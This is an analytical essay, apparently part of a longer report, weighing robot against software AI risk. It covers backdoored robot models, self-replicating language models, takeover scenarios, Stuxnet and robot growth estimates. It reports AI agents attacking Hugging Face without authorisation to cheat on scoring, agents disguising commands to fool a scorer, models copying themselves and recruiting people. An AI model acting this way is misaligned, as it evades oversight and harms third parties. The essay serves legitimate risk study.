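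*Demo Videos of MuTRAP* shows an industrial robot arm on a wheeled Segway base, with a toy knife, toy fruit and a toy hand on the table in front of it. When someone asked the robot to serve an apple and added a made-up word, it picked up the knife and cut at the toy hand. One video shows this happening on the real robot, and another shows the same robot in a normal run. The other videos are simulations.

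The high success rates come from seven language models, none larger than about 8 billion parameters, which wrote plans as text. When the request contained the secret word, the plans included between 97 and 100 percent of the intended steps, which were to find the knife, pick it up and cut the hand. The first two steps would also fit a plan for slicing an apple, so a plan could score two-thirds without harming anyone, but scores this close to 100 percent mean that nearly all the plans included the cut. Without the secret word, the models almost never planned anything harmful, which would make the backdoor hard to notice. The demonstration, one run with a toy knife, shows that a real arm can carry out such a plan, but it can't establish Al Nahian and colleagues' conclusion that the threat "can be fatal".

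Backdoors also work in models that control movement directly. *State Backdoor* (2026) reports attack success rates above 90 percent across five robot foundation models and five real-world tasks, with no loss of performance in normal use. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) found that a few tampered training examples were enough to let someone disable a robot on command while it was picking up and placing objects. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), the attackers altered five recorded demonstrations, a tenth of the training set. The arm still completed up to ten out of ten normal runs, but it dropped a screw or a piece of solder wire when the signal that triggers the backdoor was present.

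An attack on a robot can count as successful when the robot merely fails at its task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested a printed patch that confuses a robot when its camera sees it. When the attacker had full access to the model, the attack succeeded every time in simulated tasks. Without that access, it succeeded in 79 to 86 percent of cases, but the robot also failed 23.5 percent of the time with no patch and 39.5 percent of the time with a harmless one. On a real arm that was putting bread in a basket, the patch made the arm stop, and the arm started again when someone took the patch away. Stopping like this would be a problem in surgery, but it poses little danger to someone making a sandwich.

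In one widely repeated test, which involved no hidden signal, Sharrock and colleagues let their wheeled robot's battery run low and made the charger appear broken to the model steering it. They offered to fix the charger in return for a picture of a laptop screen showing a confidential document about staff due to lose their jobs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, while GPT-5 reacted differently. Häon and Stocking take this as evidence that Claude's safeguards are shallow, because the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text.

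That reading is too confident, because Claude may not have understood that the document was confidential, as Sharrock and colleagues say. In the published exchange, the tester asks the robot only to go to a colleague's desk and report what it sees, and Claude describes the screen as what looks like an email inbox. The same model got lost while trying to read the label on a grocery bag. It may have leaked the document because it couldn't read it, which is still a reason to keep the robot away from confidential documents.

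### From the laboratory to the kitchen

The researchers in these experiments chose the task and put the knife within reach, and nobody in the room had any reason to step in. In the backdoor experiments, they also controlled part of the training. A real attacker would have to get the tampered data into someone else's robot and then make sure the signal reached it. Bühler and Schutera think the first step is realistic because people who build robots from open-source software tend to trust what others in the community contribute.

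Current robots would also fail at many attacks. According to Häon and Stocking, published studies of robot foundation models typically report success on 80 to 90 percent of tasks in controlled benchmarks, and they expect worse results in real use. If an attack required five such tasks, and each succeeded independently, the whole attack would work between 33 and 59 percent of the time. The language models used to plan a robot's actions are unreliable too. Before Al Nahian and colleagues tampered with them, five of their models produced workable plans for six ordinary household tasks only 37 to 69 percent of the time, and two of the five never produced a workable plan for watching television. On errands set by Sharrock and colleagues, each run five times, the best model completed 40 percent and people steering the same robot completed 95 percent. Both sets of models are from 2025 or earlier,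 so newer ones may do better.

The numbers overstate how much this clumsiness protects people, since a robot that fails at a harmless task may also break something or hit somebody. Häon and Stocking argue that nobody will buy a household robot that fails one time in five, so makers will have to fix the failures before they can sell many robots. A robot that reliably does what its owner asks will be just as reliable for an attacker who has got past its safeguards. Alt and colleagues doubt that makers will wait until the failures are fixed, because employers have brought dangerous machines into workplaces in the past, and many workers were hurt before regulators caught up.

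Reports from outside the laboratory still mostly describe minor harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor, in which a language model summarises news stories. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a humanoid that was copying a person's movements and kicked an engineer, who was in pain afterwards. In the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026), a robot kicked and punched a customer after a push, and several staff had to restrain it and switch it off. It is unclear whether the robot was acting autonomously or someone was steering it. Perlo and colleagues also cite reports that injuries in industry increased after AI-controlled robots arrived. Injuries could have increased even though Layne's count of deaths barely changed, because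 most injuries are not fatal.

### A person could do the same

A person who wants to stab someone in a kitchen does not need a robot with tampered training data, because people can already buy knives and have better hands than any robot. The MuTRAP attack also requires someone to get the secret word into the robot's instructions. If the attacker has to say it aloud in the kitchen, he is already close enough to use the knife himself.

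Supporters of the view can answer that a robot lets an attacker act from a distance. The OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) reports that a security researcher in Germany steered robot lawnmowers in the United States and nearly ran over a journalist. He exploited flaws in the mowers' security and did not have to trick a model. Most of the model attacks above would let an attacker act from a distance only if he could also send the robot messages, change its training or put something in front of its camera.

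Distance also makes it easier to stay anonymous. The police can look for fingerprints and witnesses after a stabbing, but someone who secretly added five altered recordings to a public collection a year earlier may be very hard to trace. However, a robot's cameras may record evidence, and its maker may store its instructions, though the maker could have fewer records if the model runs entirely on the robot.

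The most important part of the reply concerns how many places an attack can reach at once. A violent person can be in only one place at a time and needs accomplices to reach more. A backdoor in a popular model would be present in every robot that runs it, and the robots, unlike accomplices, would not back out. The harm could be far worse than anything a lone attacker could do by hand, but only part of that danger comes from the robots' bodies, and the rest comes from how easily their software can be copied.

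## The view that software is the larger danger because it copies and can act through others

Some people think robots distract from the larger danger of software, which can spread and do harm without a robot. Many copies of a program can run at once, each can act on a computer in another country within seconds, and if one machine fails, the copies on other machines keep running. In the formula N × f × h × T, people who hold this view expect a large N, and also a long T because there is no single machine to switch off.

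### Recommendation systems and the off switch

*A rant against robots*, an essay on an online forum, complains that even leading researchers picture robots when they discuss AI. It argues that the most influential AI systems are those that select which videos and search results people see, and that YouTube's recommendation system is arguably the biggest influence on people's opinions in the world.

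By the essay's figures, YouTube receives 500 hours of video a minute, so watching it all as it arrived would take 30,000 people at once, day and night. YouTube also makes millions of recommendations a minute. Even one million a minute would be 1.44 billion a day. If one in a million of those persuaded somebody to skip a vaccine they needed, 1,440 people a day would skip one.

That one-in-a-million rate is invented, and the essay does not measure how much recommendations change what people do. The nearest measurements are for chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that larger models are better at changing people's political views in conversation. In another of the institute's experiments, though, people who looked up political issues with a chatbot were no more misinformed afterward than people who used an ordinary internet search.

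The essay also claims that such a system would be hard to switch off. Anyone who can reach a robot's plug can probably unplug it, but a recommendation system runs in several data centres at once, and according to the essay, even Google's chief executive probably could not stop it. The essay also gives the example of Bitcoin, a digital currency that is Byzantine-fault tolerant, meaning it keeps working correctly even when some of the computers that run it fail or send false information.

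Bitcoin is a better example than YouTube's recommendations because nobody can order all the computers it runs on to stop. Those computers belong to a great many people, whereas Google controls the machines behind YouTube and could turn recommendations off if it accepted the loss of income. One reader of the essay objected that most programs start on a particular computer with an off switch, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did. Another replied that AlphaGo was running on several computers when it first beat a professional player. Those computers still had one owner, though. A program becomes as hard to stop as Bitcoin only when it runs on computers whose owners refuse to switch it off or don't know it is there.

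The essay dismisses robots partly because self-driving cars had not yet reached the market. That reason is out of date, since driverless taxis now carry passengers.

### Several hundred million remote workers

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, considers AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. It argues that such systems could overpower humanity through their numbers, even if none were cleverer than a person.

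Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained a model can run many copies of it. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each copy then needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. If a developer's computers took a year to train the model, they could then run about 300 million copies at once. That number equals about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at five billion. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers.

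Karnofsky based these figures on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and they describe a model that arrives around 2036. At the rate that one user measured for Kimi K3, running 300 million simultaneous streams of work would take about 90 million H200 chips, far more than any developer has today. Karnofsky assumes that a developer will have equivalent computing power when the model arrives, because training it will have required that much.

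He says these systems could act without bodies by trading on financial markets, selling their research, steering robots and military equipment remotely, and recruiting people with promises, lies or threats. The recruits could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the authorities would see only an ordinary business. He argues that unplugging the servers would make things harder for the AI systems but would probably not stop them, because they might hide behind recruits or make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work while using them for something else.

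Karnofsky doesn't think running only a few copies would be safe either. If people limited human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, a system that escaped their control could rent or hack some of the rest, and it would have little competition for them.

The essay assumes that AI systems would work together against people, and leaves why they might do so for later posts. Its scenario also eventually needs bodies, since the AI systems build weapons and military equipment, in some versions with robots. The suspicious workers and officials in Timothy B. Lee's argument could notice that. They would notice less if, as Karnofsky expects, people had already put AI in charge of large numbers of robots and weapons because it was profitable. In that case robots would add to the danger of software, because the software could use every robot on a network.

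### Models that copied themselves in tests

To keep its owner from shutting it down, a model has to get a copy of itself running on someone else's computer. The UK AI Security Institute tests some of the skills this requires, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 such tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on a new computer and keep their access to it.

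The Institute warns that the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. To spread across the internet, a model would have to complete such tasks one after another without being noticed, and the Institute thought the models it tested were unlikely to manage that.

In a newer experiment that combined the steps, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into another computer, copy a model onto it and start the copy. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that needs only one data-centre chip, copied itself in 16 of 48 attempts, not counting the runs in which it refused. In a separate trial, the researchers started it on a computer in Canada with a single instruction. It spread to computers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, as each new copy attacked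 the next machine.

Models from Anthropic and OpenAI have no access to their own weights, so they had to install a larger Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero to 33 percent in seven months, although the newest, GPT-5.4, refused to take part in more than half of its runs.

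Air and colleagues made the task easy in some respects. Each target had a simple security flaw, had no other defences and could run the model. Even so, copying became less reliable along the chain. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 percent of attempts on the first target, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. With one attempt at each target, it would get through all three in about one run in a thousand. A program can improve those odds by retrying, but each failure may alert a defender.

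The technology site The Decoder describes a simulator from the same researchers in which Opus, given an unlimited supply of targets, produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The larger Qwen model ran on two chips in the experiment, so 13,000 copies of it would need 26,000 chips, all on computers that the model could break into. The copies would also be of Qwen, which is much worse at the task than Opus.

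Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were not very alarmed. One called the result "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself). Moving the model's file of about 119 gigabytes around a company's network is likely to attract attention. The experts worried more about criminals who use AI to speed up ordinary break-ins.

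The models in this experiment were also following instructions. When it published its report, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. However, Air and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some models tried to copy themselves after researchers put them under pressure or told them they would be replaced.

### Seven hundred agents and one target

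In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

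According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but took part anyway.

The incident is good evidence that f, the fraction of units that act together, can be high without central command. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined it. They had different tasks, but they shared discoveries, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals. A few hundred robots in different cities could exchange messages just as fast, but they would have to travel to reach the same target.

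OpenAI was also slow to notice. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, and the company connected it to the break-in the next day. One of its teams had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

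Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply by 12 July, before OpenAI intervened. By then, many agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators the investigators could identify, and the attack had produced little of use for cheating. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained control of a research cluster there.

However, the agents had not multiplied on their own. OpenAI had started every one and supplied the processors, so it was able to stop the tests once it understood what was happening. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the internal model that was mainly responsible. The incident therefore supports claims about how fast and numerous software agents can be, but it is much weaker evidence that they can survive an attempt to switch them off.

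Cotra, one of the investigators, takes a darker view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. This is her personal impression, and it is hard to know how anyone would measure such a distance. The part still missing would include somewhere for the AI to run that its owner can't switch off, which the tests of self-replication examine.

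### When the hands belong to a person

Häon and Stocking cite the Miami airport case, in which a program with no body allegedly acted through a person. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* that Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan. The suit alleges that Gemini drew Jonathan into a series of delusions, which ended when he killed himself.

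Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* adds that Jonathan Gavalas allegedly went to the storage site armed with knives and waited for a truck that was supposed to be carrying a humanoid robot. O'Brien's headline says that he resisted a call for a "mass casualty" event, but his father's lawyers say it was luck that no truck arrived. The case is pending, and no court has ruled on these claims.

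Most people would presumably refuse such instructions, but a chatbot can talk to millions. If 99.99 percent of them refused to help with a crime, 100 out of every million would still agree. That may be enough for a plan that needs one person with a van, but it would be little help with one that needs hundreds of people, such as Lee's weapons factory. The 999,900 who refused could also report the request, and the chatbot's provider might find it in its logs.

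A capable system could weaken this limit by hiding the purpose of the work. A courier has no reason to refuse a parcel that looks ordinary, and neither does a technician asked to replace a part. The recruits Karnofsky describes include people who don't know whom they are working for. But some tasks, such as carrying a bomb into a crowd, are hard to disguise, and a hijacked robot would still be more useful than a person for those.

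### Centrifuges at Natanz

A program can also do physical damage without a robot, through industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and furnaces. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It had reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and taken over the equipment that set the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich the uranium. The worm changed their speed until some failed, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

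Stuxnet also shows how hard it can be to combine a large N with a large h. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, but the only known physical damage was at one plant, Natanz. Stuxnet's makers wrote it to interfere only with a particular arrangement of equipment, which required detailed knowledge of the plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially confirmed this. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so somebody probably carried the worm in on a USB drive, perhaps unknowingly.

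Copying the Stuxnet worm was easy, but using it against a second plant would have required studying that plant too. A capable AI system could make this easier, because many copies of it could study documents and write code in parallel. It would still need the documents, which a plant may not keep on any connected computer, and it could not easily test the attack without similar equipment. Stuxnet therefore shows that software can break machinery, but not that it could do so at thousands of plants in one night.

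### Chips, accounts and money

A large model needs processors, accounts and money, which gives people ways to stop it. A data centre can close a customer's account, and a company that finds a stolen model on its servers can delete it.

Money looks like the weakest of these limits. At 90 cents an hour each, a thousand streams of Kimi K3's output cost about $21,600 a day, plus the cost of the input text. A system that could sell its work could keep running by earning a little over 90 cents an hour per stream, about an eighth of the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The UK AI Security Institute also found that developers were publishing more tools that let AI agents make payments and trades without supervision, with the sharpest increase in mid-2025.

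Accounts are harder to get because banks and cloud companies check their customers' identities. A system could ask a recruit to open the account, or break into a computer and use it without an account. But the recruit might change his mind, and the computer's owner might notice that it had slowed down.

How much the supply of chips limits copying depends on how large a model has to be before it is dangerous. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, the small Qwen model succeeded more often on one chip than a larger, slightly older one did on two. If small models keep improving, more of the world's existing computers will be able to run a dangerous one. Replication is harder for the most powerful models. One expert told Live Science that it was not currently feasible for a model like Anthropic's Mythos, because it would need too many resources.

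All of these limits require somebody to notice the problem. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents disguised an action by making it look as though they had run a different command. These were small tests, and the agents meant to fool an automatic scorer rather than a human investigator. But the same method could mislead a person who reads the transcript to decide whether to shut an agent down.

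### What a backup can restore

Much digital damage is reversible. A company with good backups can restore deleted files, reinstall its servers and issue new passwords, although this may take weeks and be expensive. An intruder with administrator access may be able to destroy the backups too, which is why careful companies keep a copy disconnected from the network.

Repairs also fail if the intruder can come back. In early July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal server. The company removed exposed passwords, blocked one known weakness and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the agents' first message board. According to OpenAI's timeline, the rebuilt server was ready on 8 July, and by the end of that day the agents had found other weaknesses, regained access to the internet and set up a new board.

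A backup cannot make stolen information secret again or repair broken machinery. Some of OpenAI's agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Hugging Face could delete the dataset, but not any copies that other people had already downloaded. At Natanz, a clean copy of the control software could have prevented further damage, but Iran still had to replace the broken centrifuges.

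## How fast robots could multiply

Some language models have copied themselves from one computer to another in tests, but no robot has yet built a working copy of itself from raw materials. The number of robots, N in the formula N × f × h × T, grows only as fast as people and their factories make more. If robots took over all the work of making robots, each new batch would help make the next, and robots could multiply exponentially, as bacteria do. The danger would then depend heavily on how long their number took to double. Published estimates of this doubling time range from a few months to a few years.

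### Why one robot cannot copy itself

One robot building its twin is the least likely form of self-replication, because a humanoid contains magnets, bearings, battery cells and computer chips, and making the chips alone takes an enormous factory with hundreds of specialised machines. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's research note on the subject, expect a network of factories instead. Machines would make parts for other machines until the network as a whole could produce everything in it, even though no single robot could copy itself.

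Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-replicating system can produce without outside supply. Suppose a network of robots makes 99 percent of each new robot by weight and buys only the chips. If its supplier sells it enough chips for 1,000 robots a month, the network can grow by at most 1,000 robots a month, however many factories it has. Its growth can't stay exponential under that limit, and the supplier can stop it by refusing to sell.

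### From von Neumann to a printer that prints printers

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-reproduction in the late 1940s. His imaginary machine uses its plan twice, so the plan does not have to contain a copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. One part of the machine reads the plan and builds what it describes, another duplicates the plan without interpreting it, and a control unit puts the duplicate into the new machine. Cells use DNA in a similar way, though biologists learned this only later. In one version, the machine floated among an endless supply of ready-made parts, so von Neumann did not have to explain where the parts came from.

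A summer study for NASA took up that problem in 1980. Its engineers designed a lunar factory, which NASA never built. It would start as a 100-ton "seed", dig up and refine the Moon's soil, and build a second factory in about a year. At that rate, one factory would become 1,024 after ten years. The engineers did not assume full closure, and expected to send some hard-to-make parts, such as electronics, from Earth. If those parts made up 4 percent of the weight, the 1,023 new factories would need more than 4,000 tons of them.

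Two later machines could each do part of the work of copying themselves. In 2005, researchers at Cornell University showed a tower of four motorised cubes that assembled a copy of itself in a few minutes, but people had to supply the finished cubes. By 2008 the RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath, could print about half of the parts for another RepRap, not counting nuts and bolts. Its owner still had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assemble the new printer by hand.

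The best-known warning about self-replication is *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 Wired essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines are dangerous in a way that bombs are not, because they can make many copies of themselves. He thought runaway copying on a computer network could at worst take down the network, but that it could do far more damage in the physical world. He wanted people to give up research on the most dangerous of these technologies.

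Joy's argument is strongest for engineered organisms, because living things already have closure. A bacterium needs only food and warmth to copy itself. Engineers have not achieved closure in robots, and the RepRap still needs a person to assemble it. Software has advanced faster than Joy expected, and programs can already copy themselves between computers and break machinery.

### How many robots there are now

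According to the newest count, the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. That brought the number in use to 5 million, 9 percent more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years ago. The total grew by about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots presumably replaced old ones. The federation does not foresee a sudden acceleration. It expects installations to grow by about 7 percent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

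There are far fewer humanoids, but their number is growing much faster. The federation counted 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use in 2025, excluding consumer and military robots, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. A later press release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), describes these as full-size humanoids, taller than 140 centimetres. That probably explains how Unitree alone could ship more than 5,500 humanoids that year, since its G1, at about 130 centimetres, is too short to be included.

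Counts for the first half of 2026 differ even more:

- WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100 worldwide, up from 5,100 a year earlier. The count is by the research firm Smart Analytics Global.
- The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* gives more than 22,000 worldwide, from Counterpoint Research.
- TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives more than 19,000 from China alone, from the research firm IDC. If that is 77.9 percent of the total, the world figure is about 24,000.
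- *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) mentions a Chinese industry alliance that claims more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.

The firms probably disagree about what counts as a humanoid, but they all report rapid growth. On the lowest count, shipments rose to 3.7 times their earlier level in a year, doubling about every six months. That is as fast as some estimates for self-replicating robots, but people built these robots in ordinary factories, starting from a very small number and buying parts from existing companies. Such growth can continue only until the suppliers run out of spare capacity. After that, somebody has to build more factories, and the speed of self-replication depends on how long that takes.

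Few of these humanoids are used in manufacturing. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of those sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to collect training data. Carmakers were testing them in small numbers, from single robots to tens. Of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, more than 60 percent went into entertainment, research, education and data collection, and 13 percent, or about 2,900 robots, went into manufacturing, according to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026).

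Forecasts are much higher than deliveries so far. For all of 2026, Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoids, Smart Analytics Global about 60,000 and Bank of America 90,000. For 2030, Smart Analytics Global expects half a million and Bank of America 1.2 million.

Tesla has even higher targets. Elon Musk wants to build 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Tesla was making several hundred a week in September, according to Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026), which also cites a report that the hands break and suppliers cannot keep up. A month later, Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) gave late 2027 as the new target for the first customer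 deliveries.

### Two rough calculations that give about a year

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly robots could double in number if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. They assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

One way is to compare what factories own with what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion worth of buildings and machinery and added $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. (The note prints billions by mistake.) If all of that value took the form of new buildings and machinery, replacing the original stock would take

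5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years.

This assumes that the new machines stand idle until the doubling is complete. If they start work as soon as they are ready, the stock grows continuously at 2.6 / 5.4 = 48 percent a year and doubles in about 1.4 years (2.1 years times 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2).

Davidson and Hadshar start from the simpler estimate of a two-year doubling time and adjust it. The doubling time could be longer because complex factories often take more than a year to build, and because workers account for very roughly half the cost of producing the machinery. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They conclude that it would be about a year or less. The adjustment for AI management is the largest and the hardest to check, because no AI of this kind has ever managed a factory.

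Davidson and Hadshar also calculate how long a humanoid would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They suppose that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

They consider five months too short. The $100,000 covers the use of an existing factory, but a robot population that keeps doubling soon needs new factories, and building them quickly is expensive. These costs raise the estimate to one to two years. Replacing engineers and managers with cheap AI labour might then halve it, back to about a year or less.

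This second method deserves less weight, as Davidson and Hadshar themselves say. It treats money as if it could turn directly into robots. A G1 may cost $9,000 to make, for which the same formula gives two weeks, even though a G1 cannot do a labourer's job. The method also assumes that robots can keep selling their work at today's wages, but a billion new workers would surely drive wages down.

The note is also inconsistent about its conclusion. The main text says the first doubling might take "on the order of a year", while the appendix says "on the order of a few years". A population that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years, but one that doubles every three years grows about tenfold.

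Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be faster because producers learn from experience. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, which doubles the growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar suggest the growth rate could double in this way after every one to five doublings of the robot population.

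Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the next three take nine months, and so on. The total never reaches six years, so the formula predicts an unlimited number of robots by then. That is impossible, so something must slow the process, such as materials, energy or the time it takes to learn. Davidson and Hadshar think machines might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But a fruit fly grows itself from food, and nobody knows how to build a robot that does. This estimate has much weaker support than their estimate of the first doubling.

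### How fast an economy can rebuild itself

American manufacturers buy ore from mines and electricity from power stations, and a self-replicating network would have to build those mines and power stations too. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) includes them by using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He combines these tables with figures on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

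He then looks for the highest rate at which all of this could grow if nobody consumed anything. The condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. Ax is what the industries use up as materials, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. Economists call the highest possible g the von Neumann growth rate, because von Neumann studied how fast an economy could grow by reinvesting its whole output.

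An invented economy with a single product shows how the calculation works. Its machinery is worth $120 and produces $100 worth of goods a year. Of this, $30 goes to materials and $10 to repairs, leaving $60 for new machinery. The stock of machinery grows by 60 / 120 = 50 percent a year, and with continuous reinvestment it doubles every 1.4 years. With 398 industries, a computer also has to find the right mix, so that a shortage of machine tools doesn't hold up steel production, or the reverse.

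Binder replaces human workers with $30,000 robots and the computers that control them. The table gives his results for factories that run day and night with realistic breaks for maintenance. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers have to be built | 0.79 | 11 months |
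| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New buildings and machines take time to be ready | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The price of the robots has little effect on how fast the economy could double. Even if each one cost ten times as much and needed ten times the computing power, an economy with the same working hours as today's would double in about two years. The stock of mines, mills and machine shops sets the limit, so cheap humanoids alone would not cause explosive growth.

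These rates are also for an economy that has already reorganised for growth. Construction would make up 19.5 percent of its output, compared with 4.7 percent in the United States now, and machinery 17.1 percent, compared with 1.1 percent. Binder estimates that the reorganisation would take several years.

In later work, Binder lets the robot economy change how it makes things, for example by doing without offices and driver's cabs. When the economy doubles every year, a cheap machine that wears out quickly is a better investment than one that lasts thirty years. Some old methods also become attractive again because robot workers would be cheap. A steel mill of 1947, for instance, needed less machinery than a modern one but many more workers. These changes reduce his central estimate for the doubling time to between four and eight months. He calls them a "grab bag" and is unsure about several,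 but is most confident about removing offices and other things that only people need.

Energy is the most serious physical limit in Binder's work. Building enough equipment for an economy four times the present size, only two doublings, would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran entirely on electricity from solar panels and batteries, his doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 18, and with nuclear power it would be about 17. He also estimates that energy production would take about four years to double from today's level. The estimate of four to eight months does not include a new calculation of how fast resources would run out, so it is probably too optimistic about energy.

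### From 100,000 robots to a billion

A population of 100,000 robots must double 3.3 times to reach a million and 13.3 times to reach a billion. The doubling time therefore determines whether it reaches a billion within this generation or a later one.

| Doubling time | 100,000 to 1 million | 100,000 to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (the middle of Binder's later range) | 1.7 years | 6.6 years |
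| 1 year | 3.3 years | 13.3 years |
| 3 years ("a few years") | 10 years | 40 years |
| 7 years (industrial robots recently) | 23 years | 93 years |

The table assumes that the doubling time never changes, which is unlikely over such a long period. A billion robots running all the time would also need 8,760 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, based on Binder's allowance of about one kilowatt each. That is more than a quarter of what the world now generates.

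Even the fastest of these rates is slow compared with software. Ten doublings of a one-terabyte file took a little over two hours in the earlier example, whereas ten doublings of a robot population would take five years at six months each. If robots double every year, their number grows by only 1.3 percent in a week. N is therefore practically fixed for robots during an emergency that lasts hours or days, and an attacker in a hurry would do better to seize existing robots than to build new ones. Self-replication matters because it could make N much larger before the emergency begins.

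### If people still have to do a tenth of the work

All these estimates assume full automation, and they would change a great deal if even a small share of the work still needed people. Suppose robots can do nine-tenths of the work in a network of factories, and people must do the rest. If the existing workforce moves to that remaining tenth, output can grow about tenfold before the workers are fully occupied. After that, adding robots won't increase output until somebody automates the rest of the work.

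Tesla's trouble with robot hands suggests that the remaining share is still large. The federation also says that most humanoids have specialised uses and that many need a person to steer them. Rodney Brooks expects robot hands to stay clumsy for many years. Even if better AI makes them skilful sooner, software cannot repair worn gears in their fingers.

Binder accepts that full automation may not happen, but argues that economists who predict a few percent of extra growth from AI are implicitly predicting that it will not. That is fair, but his calculation leaves out the most uncertain step, which is achieving full automation. A one-year doubling time would apply only after engineers had solved problems that they have worked on for decades.

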